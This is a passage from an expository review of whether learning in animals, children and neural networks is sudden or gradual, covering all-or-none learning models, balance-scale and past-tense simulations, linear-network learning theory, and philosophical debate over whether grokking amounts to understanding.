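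Suppose that each learner fails every time until it suddenly masters the task, and that it has a chance of 0.1 of doing so on each trial. Every individual curve is a step. The group's average success after t trials is

1 − 0.9^t,

which is 65 per cent after 10 trials and 88 per cent after 20.

Gradual learners can produce exactly the same average. In many theories of conditioning, the strength V of an association changes on each trial by

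ΔV = k(λ − V),

where λ is the greatest strength the association can reach and k is the learning rate. If λ is 1, k is 0.1 and V is the chance of success, each learner closes a tenth of the remaining gap on every trial, and its chance of success after t trials is also 1 − 0.9^t. The averages are identical, but the two groups differ in how often the same learner succeeds twice in a row.

| Trials so far | Average success in both groups | Sudden learners who succeed on this test and the next | Gradual learners who do so |
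|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 88% | 78% |

Averaging also distorts curves when nobody learns suddenly. Psychologists long believed that practice follows a power law, in which a learner removes a shrinking fraction of the remaining error as practice goes on. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) fitted curves to individual learners and found that an exponential, in which that fraction stays constant, usually fits better. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* (2026) cites their result as a reason not to treat its average curve as a law about individual pupils. It adds that an average can rise because the weaker learners stop practising.

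The apparent slowdown arises because learners differ in speed, a case that *Power laws of learning and forgetting* analyses mathematically. Suppose that each learner's error falls as e^(−kt), and that k varies between learners according to an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1. The average error is then

1/(1 + 0.1t),

which is a power function. It falls to a half after 10 trials but takes 90 to reach a tenth. A single learner with a k of 0.1 would have almost no error left by then. The group seems to slow down because the fast learners have finished and the remaining errors come from the slow ones. Heathcote's finding is therefore strong evidence against trusting averages, but it is no evidence for sudden learning, since an exponential is as smooth as a power function.

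### Performance before the last error

Psychologists in the 1960s looked for sudden learning in tasks where people had to discover a rule. In a typical task, people saw cards that varied in colour, shape and size, and had to work out which feature decided the category. Restle (1962) proposed that after each error people pick new hypotheses at random, without using what they saw on earlier trials. Bower and Trabasso developed a similar theory. If these theories were right, people would perform at chance until they found the relevant feature, and perfectly from then on.

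*Application of a Model to Paired-Associate Learning* (Bower, 1961) had applied the same all-or-none idea to memorizing. In the experiment, 29 students learned whether the answer to each of ten pairs of consonants was 1 or 2. The average over all items made improvement look steady, reaching 96 per cent correct by the seventh trial, but accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent on the items that a student would still get wrong later.

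The standard test of all-or-none learning uses accuracy on the trials before a learner's last error. That accuracy should stay flat if learning is all-or-none and rise if it is gradual. Accuracy after the last error is perfect by definition, so a jump at that point is not evidence for either view.

Suppes and Ginsberg (1963), in *A Fundamental Property of All-or-None Models*, applied the test to seven experiments with children, adults and rats. Accuracy before the last error did not change significantly over trials in any of 16 comparisons. But they suspected that this time averaging was hiding gradual improvement, because the data for any one trial mixed fast learners who had almost mastered the task with slow ones who were just starting. They therefore divided each learner's trials before the last error into quarters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in three of the experiments.

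| Learners and task | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students choosing between two keys, one always rewarded | 45 | 45 | 54 | 79 |
| Rats in a T-shaped maze | 51 | 50 | 57 | 72 |
| Children recognizing quadrilaterals | 66 | 63 | 55 | 63 |

Six of the ten curves now departed significantly from a flat line. Most were nearly flat at first and rose towards the end, so learners often improved before they stopped making errors. Suppes and Ginsberg judged that the all-or-none model accounted for about two thirds to three quarters of the data. *Concept formation by kindergarten children in a card sorting task* also found the model inadequate, because the few correct answers children gave before mastering a problem came mostly near the end of that period.

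As a compromise, Suppes and Ginsberg suggested that a task might involve two elements, each learned all at once. On each trial the learner responds to one of them, chosen at random, so someone who has learned only one knows the answer half the time and guesses otherwise. If guesses are right 45 per cent of the time, as the students' were at first, a half-trained learner would be right 72.5 per cent of the time. The students did somewhat better in the last quarter, at 79 per cent, and Suppes and Ginsberg did not fit the model to their data. But the model shows how a few hidden steps can look like gradual improvement even in one person.

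Some tasks have two parts. Trabasso and Bower (1964), in *Component Learning in the Four-Category Concept Problem*, asked 40 students to sort cards into four categories that depended on both colour and shape. They told two other groups of 40 one half of the rule, so these students had to discover only the other half. Multiplying the two groups' accuracies predicted the learning curve of the students who had to find both halves. The predicted average was 18.4 errors per student, and the actual average was 18.7. If a student solves each half suddenly, accuracy should rise from 25 per cent to 50 and then to 100.

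Trabasso and Bower point out that the multiplication rule works equally well for parts that students learn gradually, so its success does not show that students learned the parts suddenly. Trabasso and Bower therefore looked for separate evidence of sudden learning in the students' responses. Earlier experiments on simpler problems, with one relevant feature, had also supported sudden learning, because accuracy stayed at 50 per cent until students solved the problem.

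### Finding the moment of change in animals

Animals cannot report that they have found a rule, and their responses vary a lot from trial to trial. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) looked for sudden changes in the records of individual animals. The animals included pigeons pecking a lit key that signalled food, rabbits blinking before a puff of air, rats entering a food hopper or running a maze, and mice searching for a hidden platform in water.

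Gallistel and colleagues analyzed the running total of each animal's responses. The total climbs in a straight line while the response rate is constant, and the line bends when the rate changes. An algorithm finds the trial where the bend is greatest and tests whether the rates before and after it differ by more than chance would explain. In most animals, responding rose abruptly, often in something close to a single step. The researchers concluded that the smooth learning curve was an artifact of group averaging. They suggested that an animal collects evidence about when food will come and begins to respond once the evidence passes a decision threshold.

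Harris (2011) tested this on rats in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*. Each rat received 360 trials in which a 30-second light or sound preceded a food pellet, and Harris counted how often the rat put its head into the food tray. He fitted each rat's record with a Weibull function, a curve that can describe either a step or a slow rise. For the 22 rats he analysed, responding reached 10 per cent of its final level on trial 24 on average, then took another 129 trials to reach 90 per cent. This rise took between 7 and 357 trials, so a few rats did change quickly.

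When Harris lined up the rats' records on their change points, however, average responding jumped from one trial to the next. To find out why, he simulated rats whose learning was perfectly smooth and added random variation like that in the real records. The simulated rats showed almost the same jump. The algorithm tends to choose points where responding rose sharply by chance, and lining up the records puts all these chance rises on the same trial. The random variation had a standard deviation of half the final response rate, so even without learning, responding would rise by at least 70 per cent of that rate between neighbouring trials about 16 per cent of the time.

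This undermines the aligned curves but does not fully settle how each rat learned. The fitted functions explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in responding, and a smooth curve through data this noisy could hide several smaller steps. Other studies of individual animals give mixed results. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* (2016) examined 20 rodents and found that most transitions took 10 to 20 trials, though some took close to one. It estimated performance over a window of 19 trials, which could make a sudden change appear to take about that long. Some of the animals also got worse for a while within a session, which fits neither a single step nor a smooth rise.

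In rabbits, the answer may depend on what researchers measure. Garcia, Mauk and colleagues (2003) found that the sizes of conditioned eyelid movements fell into two rough clusters, as expected if the rabbit either responded or did not. Kehoe, Ludvig and colleagues (2008) followed a related movement of the rabbit's inner eyelid trial by trial in *Magnitude and Timing of Nictitating Membrane Movements During Classical Conditioning*, and Harris reports that its size grew continuously over training. The two findings are compatible if each response is nearly all-or-none but large responses become steadily more common or stronger.

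In their later joint paper, *Information, certainty, and learning*, Harris and Gallistel determine when each rat learned. One measure is the trial after which the rat always responds more during the signal than it does overall. This shows when responding appeared without assuming that it appeared all at once.

### How thresholds can create a step

Averages can hide sudden learning, but a threshold can also make gradual learning look sudden. If an animal responds fully once an association is strong enough, and not at all before then, its behaviour will change suddenly even though the association grows steadily. With a learning rate of 0.02 and a threshold at half the maximum strength, the animal would show no response for 34 trials and respond fully from the 35th. Exact-match scoring has the same effect on a language model's results, although the threshold is then in the test rather than in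 the learner.

Harris used a milder kind of threshold, which is subtracted from the strength of the association. The response rate is

R = λ(1 − e^(−kt)) − θ,

or zero if this is negative, where θ is the threshold. This described the rats' records as well as the Weibull function did. In a second experiment, 17 rats learned about two signals, one always followed by food and the other only a third of the time. If the threshold belongs to the rat's way of responding and not to a particular signal, it should be the same for both. A model with a shared threshold did significantly better than separate Weibull functions once Harris corrected for the number of adjustable constants.

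But a subtracted threshold delays the start of responding without making the rise any steeper. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the final response rate takes ln 9/k trials whatever θ is. One typical rat reached those levels on trials 13 and 88, which implies a threshold at about 24 per cent of the association's full strength. An unusually late rat reached them on trials 113 and 222, which implies about 89 per cent. For the wait to last ten times as long as the rise, the threshold would have to be within a few ten-billionths of full strength. Explaining why some animals wait a long time and then change within a few trials therefore requires something else, such as a response that is itself all-or-none.

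A gradual change in behaviour doesn't prove that learning is gradual either. Harris acknowledges that the decision theory can produce a slow rise if the threshold or the evidence varies enough from trial to trial. An animal near its threshold would then respond on some trials and not on others.

### Learning without visible progress

The all-or-none theories also assumed that people learn nothing useful before they solve a problem. Trabasso and Bower (1966), in *Presolution Dimensional Shifts in Concept Identification*, tested this by repeatedly changing which of two features was relevant while people were still looking for the answer. If people chose hypotheses at random without remembering earlier trials, these changes should have made no difference, but people took longer to learn. Trabasso and Bower suggested that people rule out features that do not fit but forget them after a while.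 People whose answers are still at chance may therefore have already ruled out many wrong answers.

Something similar may happen in conditioning. Balsam, Drew and Gallistel, in *Time and Associative Learning*, argue that animals learn the time between a signal and food very quickly, before they start to respond in anticipation. If they are right, even a change point found without error would mark when the animal starts responding, not when it starts learning.

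Rosenberg and colleagues (2021) found a clearer case of sudden improvement in mice that roamed freely in a branching labyrinth with water at one of its 64 end points. A mouse made about 2,000 choices of direction an hour and could find its way to the water after only about ten rewards. Many of the mice also began abruptly, from one minute to the next, to make long, direct runs to the water. The researchers took this as a sign of sudden insight into the maze's layout. A direct run requires several correct turns in a row, so counting direct runs exaggerates progress in single choices, as exact-match scoring does. Those choices must still have improved quickly for the runs to change within a minute.

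The brain can also keep changing after performance has stopped improving. *Do Mice Grok?* (2024) reanalysed brain recordings from mice that kept practising after they had learned to tell smells apart. Their accuracy stayed near its maximum, but activity in a brain area that processes smell came to differ more clearly between categories. A classifier using this activity at first got some examples wrong but could classify them correctly later. This resembles the slow changes inside a network that has already fitted its training data. In grokking, however, the network's own answers eventually improve. The mice had little room to do better, and the improvement was in what researchers could decode from their neurons.

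Löwe and colleagues (2024) compared people and networks on the same task. People judged which way coloured dots were moving. During the experiment, the colour began to predict the right answer, but nobody told them. Only some people noticed, after different delays, and they switched strategy abruptly. Simple networks trained by ordinary gradual updates behaved similarly. Some never used the colour, while others suddenly began to after a delay.

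In these networks, each input passed through an adjustable gate, and a penalty during training pushed the gates towards zero. The networks could learn something about colour while the colour gate kept that knowledge from affecting their answers. Random variation in the updates then helped some gates open, and performance then improved quickly. The sudden switches depended on both the penalty and the randomness. The experiment shows that a strategy can change suddenly without a special process of insight, though people's brains may produce such changes in a different way.

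## Can gradual learning in a network produce stages like those of child development?

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget argued that children's reasoning develops in stages. A child reasons in much the same way for a long time and then moves on to a qualitatively different way. *Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007) gives the example of young children who judge the amount of lemonade in a glass by its height and ignore its width. If a network that changes only slightly after each example can go through similar stages, stages in a child's answers do not prove that the child's mind changed suddenly.

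### Four rules for a balance scale

Most of this debate concerns one task, in which a child sees a scale with blocks on pegs on both sides and predicts which side will go down when the experimenter releases it. The correct method is to multiply the number of blocks on each side by their distance from the centre. The side with the larger product, called the torque, goes down. In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children progress through four rules.

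Suppose there are three blocks on the second peg on the left and two on the fourth peg on the right. The torques are 6 and 8, so the right side goes down. The last column of the table shows what happens if the experimenter takes one block off the left side.

| Rule | Method | Three blocks against two | Two blocks against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Compare only the number of blocks | Left | Balance |
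| II | Use distance only if the numbers are equal | Left | Right |
| III | Consider both, and guess if they conflict | A guess | Right |
| IV | Compare the torques | Right | Right |

Children can get worse at some problems as they progress through the rules. Rules I and II always give the right answer when the side with more blocks goes down even though its blocks are closer to the centre. Rule III is right on these problems only a third of the time, according to the expected scores in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* by Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015). Children's scores on them therefore follow a U-shaped curve, as language models' scores sometimes do.

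### A network without rules

The model in James McClelland's *Parallel distributed processing* (1989) contains none of these rules. The network has ten inputs for the number of blocks and ten for distance. The two kinds of input feed separate pairs of hidden units, so the network combines them only in its last step. One output stands for the left side going down and the other for the right.

Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task*, describe a later version of the model. Its answer counts as "left" if the left output is above two thirds, "right" if it is below one third, and "balance" if it is in between. The training set contains all 625 combinations of one to five blocks and five pegs on each side, plus nine extra copies of every problem in which the distances are equal. As a result, the number of blocks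 differs between the sides in 80 per cent of the training problems, but distance differs in only 29 per cent. The network therefore becomes sensitive to the number of blocks first, although training makes only small changes to its connections.

The cutoffs help to turn this gradual learning into stages. As a simplified example, suppose that both sides have the same number of blocks and that the output for the side with the greater distance is

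1/(1 + e^(−kd)),

where d is the difference in distance and k is the network's sensitivity to it. The output passes two thirds when kd reaches 0.69. If k grows steadily from zero, the network at first answers "balance" every time, as Rule I predicts. It starts to get problems with a difference of four pegs right when k is 0.17, those with a difference of two when k is 0.35, and those with a difference of one when k is 0.69. From then on it follows Rule II. A test that used only one-peg differences would show a single abrupt change, while a more varied test would show that the change took place by degrees.

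The order of the stages depends heavily on the training problems. Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994), in *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*, trained a different kind of network without a large share of equal-distance problems, and it skipped Rules I and II. McClelland had argued that children often lift different numbers of objects but rarely place objects at different distances from a pivot. Schapiro and McClelland acknowledge that this may not be why children start with the number of blocks. Distance may be harder to notice because it depends on the positions of both the blocks and the pivot.

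### Networks that grow

Shultz and colleagues thought that a qualitative change in reasoning might require a change in the network's structure. They used cascade-correlation, a method that adds hidden units during training. The network starts with only input and output units. When its error stops falling fast enough, the method trains a pool of candidate units so that their responses correlate with the remaining errors. It then adds the candidate with the strongest correlation, freezes that unit's incoming connections, and resumes training the output connections.

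Of 16 networks, 11 went through all four rules in order, often wavering between neighbouring rules. The networks added 24 units between them. Shultz and colleagues linked 13 of these units to quick progress: seven to Rule III, five to Rule IV and only one to Rule II. Yet all 16 networks reached Rule II, so nearly all made the change from Rule I by adjusting existing connections. Of the changes between rules, this is the one that researchers most often describe as sudden in children.

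Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, questioned whether such networks learn the same rules as people. They sorted the answers of cascade-correlation networks into statistical classes and found strong evidence that the networks do not master torque. Some networks also learned rules that nobody had seen in people.

An overall score can easily hide this failure. Some older children add the number of blocks to the distance instead of multiplying the two. That method gives the right answer to 573 of the 625 possible problems, or 92 per cent. Shultz and colleagues credited a network with Rule IV if it got at least 20 of 24 test problems right, and a network that only added would almost always have passed.

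### Tests for a real discontinuity

Researchers have tested whether a change of rule is discontinuous using catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how gradual changes in conditions can cause sudden changes in a system. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996) replicated McClelland's simulations and applied tests based on this theory in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*. They found no evidence of stage transitions and concluded that such networks cannot reproduce the positive results of similar tests on children.

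Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from Rule I to Rule II*, looked for five signs of a discontinuity in 314 children aged 6 to 10 and found four. Two of the signs were that the children's scores fell into two clusters and that few children scored in between. The other two came from a series of nine problems with two blocks on each side. The blocks on the left stayed on the first peg, while those on the right moved out from the second peg to the sixth and then back.

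A child might switch from Rule I to Rule II as the difference in distance grows. If the child then keeps using Rule II as the difference shrinks, even at differences that earlier produced wrong answers, the answers show hysteresis, which physicists also look for in phase transitions. The fifth sign, a clearer split between the clusters when the scale held more blocks, did not appear.

The table gives Schapiro and McClelland's count of the patterns in children and in two versions of the network. The networks' scale had only five pegs, so their series was shorter.

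| Pattern | Example (1 = right) | Children | 1989 network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong again at a smaller difference (hysteresis) | 000111100 | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Right from then on (sudden jump) | 000111111 | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Wrong again at the same difference | 000111000 | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

The 1989 network could not show hysteresis or a lasting jump, because its connections stayed fixed during the test and one answer had no effect on the next. Schapiro and McClelland added random noise and a limited kind of learning, in which the network adjusted its attention to blocks and to distance after each answer to move its outputs closer to that answer. For example, outputs of 0.83 for left and 0.21 for right count as "left", so the network adjusted its attention to bring them closer to 1 and 0. The extended network showed all four signs that Jansen and van der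 Maas had found in children, although its sensitivity to distance still changed gradually.

The children improved during the session, so many of them were probably learning from the test itself. This considerably weakens the argument from hysteresis, because hysteresis is good evidence of two separate states only if nothing else changes as the task is varied in one direction and then back.

The extended network matches the small jumps better than the large ones. Half of the 26 children who jumped did so when the difference grew from one peg to two, as expected from a slight increase in sensitivity. But 11 of the 26 jumped only at a difference of four or five, and the network never jumped at four. Schapiro and McClelland call such cases rare, but they are rare only among all 314 children, not among those who jumped. Another nine children jumped in a control series where only the blocks' shade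 changed, so some jumps may have come from seeing similar problems repeatedly.

The children's scores before and after the series also suggest a mixture of gradual and sudden change. Among those who started with the score expected from Rule I and then improved, 57 per cent ended up between the scores for Rules I and II, compared with 89 per cent in the extended network. An intermediate score could mean that a child is partly sensitive to distance, or that the child switches between two complete rules. A 2003 model by van Rijn and colleagues, which either used distance fully or ignored it, could also produce all three patterns in the table, so the patterns alone do not show how children represent the task.

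The transitions may also differ. Jansen and colleagues tried to bring them about in 420 children. Moving the blocks gradually outwards led 46 per cent of children using Rule I to adopt Rule II, whether or not they saw the right answers, compared with 6 per cent in a control group without feedback. Children already using Rule II mostly needed feedback before they changed, and their gains had disappeared two weeks later. The researchers suggest that the change from Rule I to Rule II is discontinuous, but the change from Rule II to Rule III may be gradual.

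Whether children seem to follow distinct rules can also depend on the test. Hofman and colleagues compared a paper test taken by 779 children with an online game played by 808. A model with distinct rules fitted the paper answers best. In the game, children had 20 seconds per problem and were told immediately whether they were right. A mixed model fitted the game answers better, because children in the same group were more likely to be right when the torques differed more. The children in the two datasets also differed in age and practice, so the test format may not be the only reason for the different results.

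### From "went" to "goed" and back

A similar dispute arose over English verbs. Children often say "went" at first, later sometimes say "goed", and eventually return to "went". The usual explanation is that they have discovered the rule of adding "-ed" and apply it too widely. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network that had no such rule built in to convert the sounds of a verb into those of its past tense. It started with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and learned them well. The researchers then added 410 verbs, most of them regular. The network began to add "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right, and later recovered.

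Pinker and Prince objected in 1988 that the sudden enlargement of the network's training vocabulary had caused the dip. It raised the share of regular verbs from 20 to 80 per cent in one step, and children's vocabularies show no such jump when their errors begin. If the objection is right, the network's U-shaped curve results from how the researchers scheduled its training and does not explain why children go through the same sequence.

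Plunkett and Marchman responded with networks that had a hidden layer. In 1991 simulations, they kept the set of verbs the same throughout training, and the networks still got worse at some verbs and then recovered, because different ways of forming the past tense competed for the same connections. Plunkett's *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition* describes experiments that varied the number of verbs in each class, how often each verb appeared, and whether irregular verbs shared sound patterns.

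In 1993 Plunkett and Marchman enlarged the vocabulary step by step, which is closer to a child's experience. But Marcus pointed out in 1995 that the dip in accuracy in this simulation came only after an abrupt change in the training schedule. The simulations with a constant vocabulary are therefore the better answer to Pinker and Prince, although the dips in those simulations came at different times for different verbs rather than in one distinct period.

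### Why small steps can lead to a long wait

These simulations show that stages can occur, but they don't explain why a network that learns in small steps should change little for a long time and then change quickly. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) works this out exactly for a linear network with two layers of connections. The network learns which properties belong to which things, such as that a canary can fly. Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between things and properties into independent patterns. One pattern might separate animals from plants, and another might separate birds from fish. Each pattern has a strength s, which is larger if the pattern accounts for more of the data.

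Suppose that the first layer represents a pattern with strength u and the second with strength v. The whole network then represents it with strength a = uv, and learning is complete when a equals s. Training changes each layer in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by the strength of the other layer:

τ du/dt = v(s − uv)

τ dv/dt = u(s − uv)

Here τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. If the two layers start out equally strong, these equations combine into

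τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Learning is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because little error remains. With a starting strength of a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ)/(e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

and the pattern reaches half its final strength at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

If a₀ is 0.001, a pattern with s = 3 reaches half strength at about 1.3τ and one with s = 1 at about 3.5τ. The network therefore learns the stronger pattern almost completely while the weaker one has hardly begun to grow. How fast a single-layer network learns does not depend on what another layer has already learned, so every pattern grows fastest at the start and reaches half strength at about 0.7τ, whatever its strength. Two layers are enough to produce stages, even if no new units appear and every connection changes gradually.

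Starting with weaker connections makes the wait longer. The table shows this for a pattern with s = 1.

| Starting strength a₀ | Time to reach 10% of full strength | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2τ | 2.2τ |
| 0.001 | 2.4τ | 2.2τ |
| 0.000001 | 5.8τ | 2.2τ |

Early growth is exponential, so each tenfold reduction in the starting strength, a₀, adds 1.15τ to the wait but does not make the rise faster. Saxe and colleagues say that the transition can be arbitrarily sharp, which is true if the rise is measured relative to the wait. But for the wait to last ten times as long as the rise, a₀ would have to be about 10⁻²⁰. This mechanism easily explains moderate plateaus, but very long ones would need an additional cause.

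The theory also explains why a network learns broad distinctions before fine ones, as young children often do. The difference between animals and plants affects more of the data than the difference between birds and fish, so it has a larger s.

Learning broad distinctions before fine ones can produce temporary errors. Suppose a network learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, of which only the canary can fly. When the network has learned only the average across all four, its score for "a salmon can fly" is 0.25. Once it separates animals from plants, the score rises to 0.5, because one of the two animals flies. The score falls to zero only when the network separates birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones. A network can therefore get worse at something and recover without a change in its training data, the kind of intervention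 that Pinker and Prince criticized.

The exact solution requires weak starting connections, slow learning and nearly uncorrelated inputs. It also covers only linear networks, which cannot learn many of the tasks that nonlinear ones can. Saxe and colleagues compared their solution with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network. That network's internal representations also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. This striking resemblance does not prove that the same equations apply to nonlinear networks.

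In *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022), Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen extended the theory to networks in which gates open and close linear pathways depending on the input. Such a network is nonlinear as a whole, but its pathways still follow similar equations, and the ones that learn fastest come to dominate. The researchers set the gates in advance, whereas an ordinary nonlinear network has to learn when each unit should be active.

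## Does a sudden gain in performance mark the start of understanding?

The word "grok" comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where it means to understand something completely. Some descriptions of grokking take the name literally. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents grokking as a discovery about how models get from memorization to "true understanding", and compares the jump in test accuracy to an "aha moment".

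Experiments on grokking show that a network gets better at answering new cases and, for modular addition, that it uses a general method to do so. Philosophers and scientists who accept these results still disagree about whether this counts as understanding.

### What counts as more than memorizing?

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected. They describe three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects many descriptions of one thing. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, had an internal feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. A model understands the state of the world if it links such concepts into facts or keeps track of a changing situation. It reaches the highest level, principled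 understanding, by finding a compact circuit that connects facts it had only memorized.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is modular addition. The network started with separate facts, such as 55 + 71 = 13 modulo 113, and ended with a method that produces them all. They argue that this meets the main conditions philosophers set for understanding why something is so, because the method relies on true facts about geometry, brings many cases under one principle and works for new cases. None of these conditions requires a sudden change. Induction heads also form quickly and follow a general procedure, but Beckmann and Queloz do not count them as principled understanding, because copying a token does not connect any facts.

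Havlík's *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* treats grokking as a phase transition from memorization to understanding, in which many small changes add up to a qualitative jump. He takes this as evidence against the view that networks only repeat what they have stored. He calls an ability emergent if it belongs to the whole network and cannot be deduced from the behaviour of single neurons. But this criterion does not separate understanding from memorization, since memorized answers can also be spread across many weights. Nanda and colleagues also explained how their network generalizes by examining its weights, which comes close to the kind of explanation Havlík considers out of reach. Their explanation describes waves across many neurons, though, so he may still be right that describing neurons one by one is not enough.

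Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell set a more specific standard in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. A system has emergent properties if it becomes organized in a way that makes its behaviour predictable from a simpler description. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and mass to predict its flow without following each molecule. The paper lists five conditions, at least some of which should hold. The last column of the table applies them to the network that learned addition modulo 113.

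| Condition | What it requires | Modular addition network |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts produces a new organization with a simpler description | No, its size stayed the same |
| Criticality | A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces such an organization | Disputed |
| Compression | The system uses compressed internal representations | Yes, a few waves replace thousands of stored sums |
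| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" for encoding regularities | Yes, the waves |
| Generalization | Abilities learned on one task help with different tasks | Only for new sums of the same kind |

The circuit can therefore reasonably be called emergent, and this would be equally true if accuracy had risen slowly. Krakauer and his co-authors would still not call the network intelligent. A calculator also has efficient methods for arithmetic, but it cannot adapt them to new problems the way physicists applied the inverse-square law to gravity, electricity and sound.

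They also describe sudden learning that depends on understanding. Monkeys and people learned two sets of associations between symbols by trial and error, and their brains gradually came to represent which set applied. People given verbal instructions formed the same neural organization within minutes. They learned quickly because they understood the instructions, whereas grokking takes thousands of passes through the data.

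### A jump without understanding

A system's performance can jump without the system gaining a new kind of ability. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once its last part is in place. Even pure memorization can produce a jump. Suppose a system fills in a look-up table one entry at a time, and a test gives credit only for ten right answers in a row. The system passes 0.1 per cent of the time when the table is half full, 35 per cent when it is nine tenths full, and every time when it is complete. Most of the gain comes from the last tenth of the entries.

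Success on new cases is better evidence, because the table has no entries for them. But accuracy on new cases can also jump for reasons unrelated to understanding. In the linear models that grok, accuracy rose when a steadily falling error crossed a tolerance the researchers chose. *Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces grokking in a 23-layer network partly to batch normalization, a rescaling step that works differently during testing than during training. It concludes that a switch from memorization to generalization does not fully explain grokking in deep networks.

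A system could even come to understand more while its score falls. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up stored measurements and gets 83 per cent of the test questions right. The other uses the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76 per cent right. A system that switched from the table to the formula would lose seven percentage points, but many people would say it now understood falling objects better.

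Berti and colleagues write that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and these examples suggest the same is true of understanding. Grokking in modular addition is good evidence of understanding only because the network solves new sums and researchers found the method it uses. If accuracy had risen evenly throughout training and the network had formed the same circuit, the evidence would be equally good.

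### A difference in kind without a jump

The gradual growth of the circuit for modular addition also does not show that the finished network differs from the memorizing one only in degree. The ancient puzzle of the heap is similar. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to make one, yet a million grains can. Heaps exist even though the word "heap" has no sharp boundary.

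In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) gives an example even closer to grokking. Someone can recite a text from memory while looking at the page, or spell out every word without help from memory. Wittgenstein points out that a continuous series of cases lies between the two. Nobody concludes from this that reciting and reading are the same.

Gradual change does not prove a difference in kind either, since water that warms from 20 to 30 degrees is still water. For modular addition, the evidence for such a difference comes from interventions. Deleting the key frequencies ruins the finished network's answers, while at the end of memorization the network can answer its training sums without them.

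Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that understanding comes in degrees and requires compression. A hypothesis H compresses the data D if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits, L(D | H) is the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained, and L(D) is the length of a plain list of the data. Each answer modulo 113 takes about 6.8 bits, so a list of the answers to the network's 3,830 training sums takes about 26,000 bits. A list for the whole table takes about 87,000. The rule "add and take the remainder" is much shorter, and its length stays the same however many sums it covers.

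Freeborn places pure memorization at zero on this scale, because it achieves no real compression. A system with a rule for half the table and a list for the rest would fall in between. Compression alone is not enough, however. An image classifier that identifies objects by their usual background also compresses its training data, but does not capture the regularity that matters.

### When would a grokking network start to understand?

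Even if the finished network understands modular addition, it is hard to say when that understanding began. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the circuit began to form at about epoch 1,400, but the network learned to solve new sums only during cleanup, between about epochs 9,400 and 14,000.

Someone who thinks that understanding means having the right mechanism might say it starts at epoch 1,400 or soon after. Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe a common objection to such accounts. We would hesitate to say that people understand Newton's law of gravitation if they keep misapplying it, even if their brains encode the law. The network is in a similar position between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, because it contains part of the method but still gets new sums wrong.

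In a language model, that situation may be permanent. Beckmann and Queloz describe research that found a circuit for judging whether an argument is logically valid. Other mechanisms, which respond to whether the content is plausible, can override it. The models were therefore less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd.

If understanding is an ability, it starts when the network can solve new sums, but it is still unclear how many it must solve. If it had to get 50 in a row right, a network with 90 per cent accuracy would pass only 0.5 per cent of the time, and one with 99 per cent accuracy would pass 61 per cent. Under this test, understanding would start near the end of the rise in accuracy, and under a more lenient one it would start earlier. An ability-based account would also miss an earlier change, in which the network's answers to the training sums come to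 depend on the circuit while it is still forming. Those answers were already right, so the change doesn't show in the network's behaviour on those sums.

The last possibility is that the network understands only once the memorized answers are gone. In summarizing principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz say that a model stops relying on memorized facts and discovers a circuit, but in modular addition these two events are thousands of epochs apart, so it is unclear whether understanding has to wait for the first. Requiring all memorized answers to disappear would be too strict, because someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 can still understand multiplication. Language models can also combine the two, according to a study Beckmann and Queloz cite, in which removing certain weights from a model suppressed its verbatim recitation but largely preserved its logical reasoning.

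Freeborn's definition avoids this problem. It says that a system understands something if it contains a model of it that does more than memorize and can use that model to work out answers, whatever else the system has stored. This favours placing the start of understanding in the period when the circuit comes to determine the answers to new sums, which lasts about 4,600 epochs. For any single sum, the right answer first gets the highest score at an exact step, but that step can differ between sums.

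### "Now I can go on"

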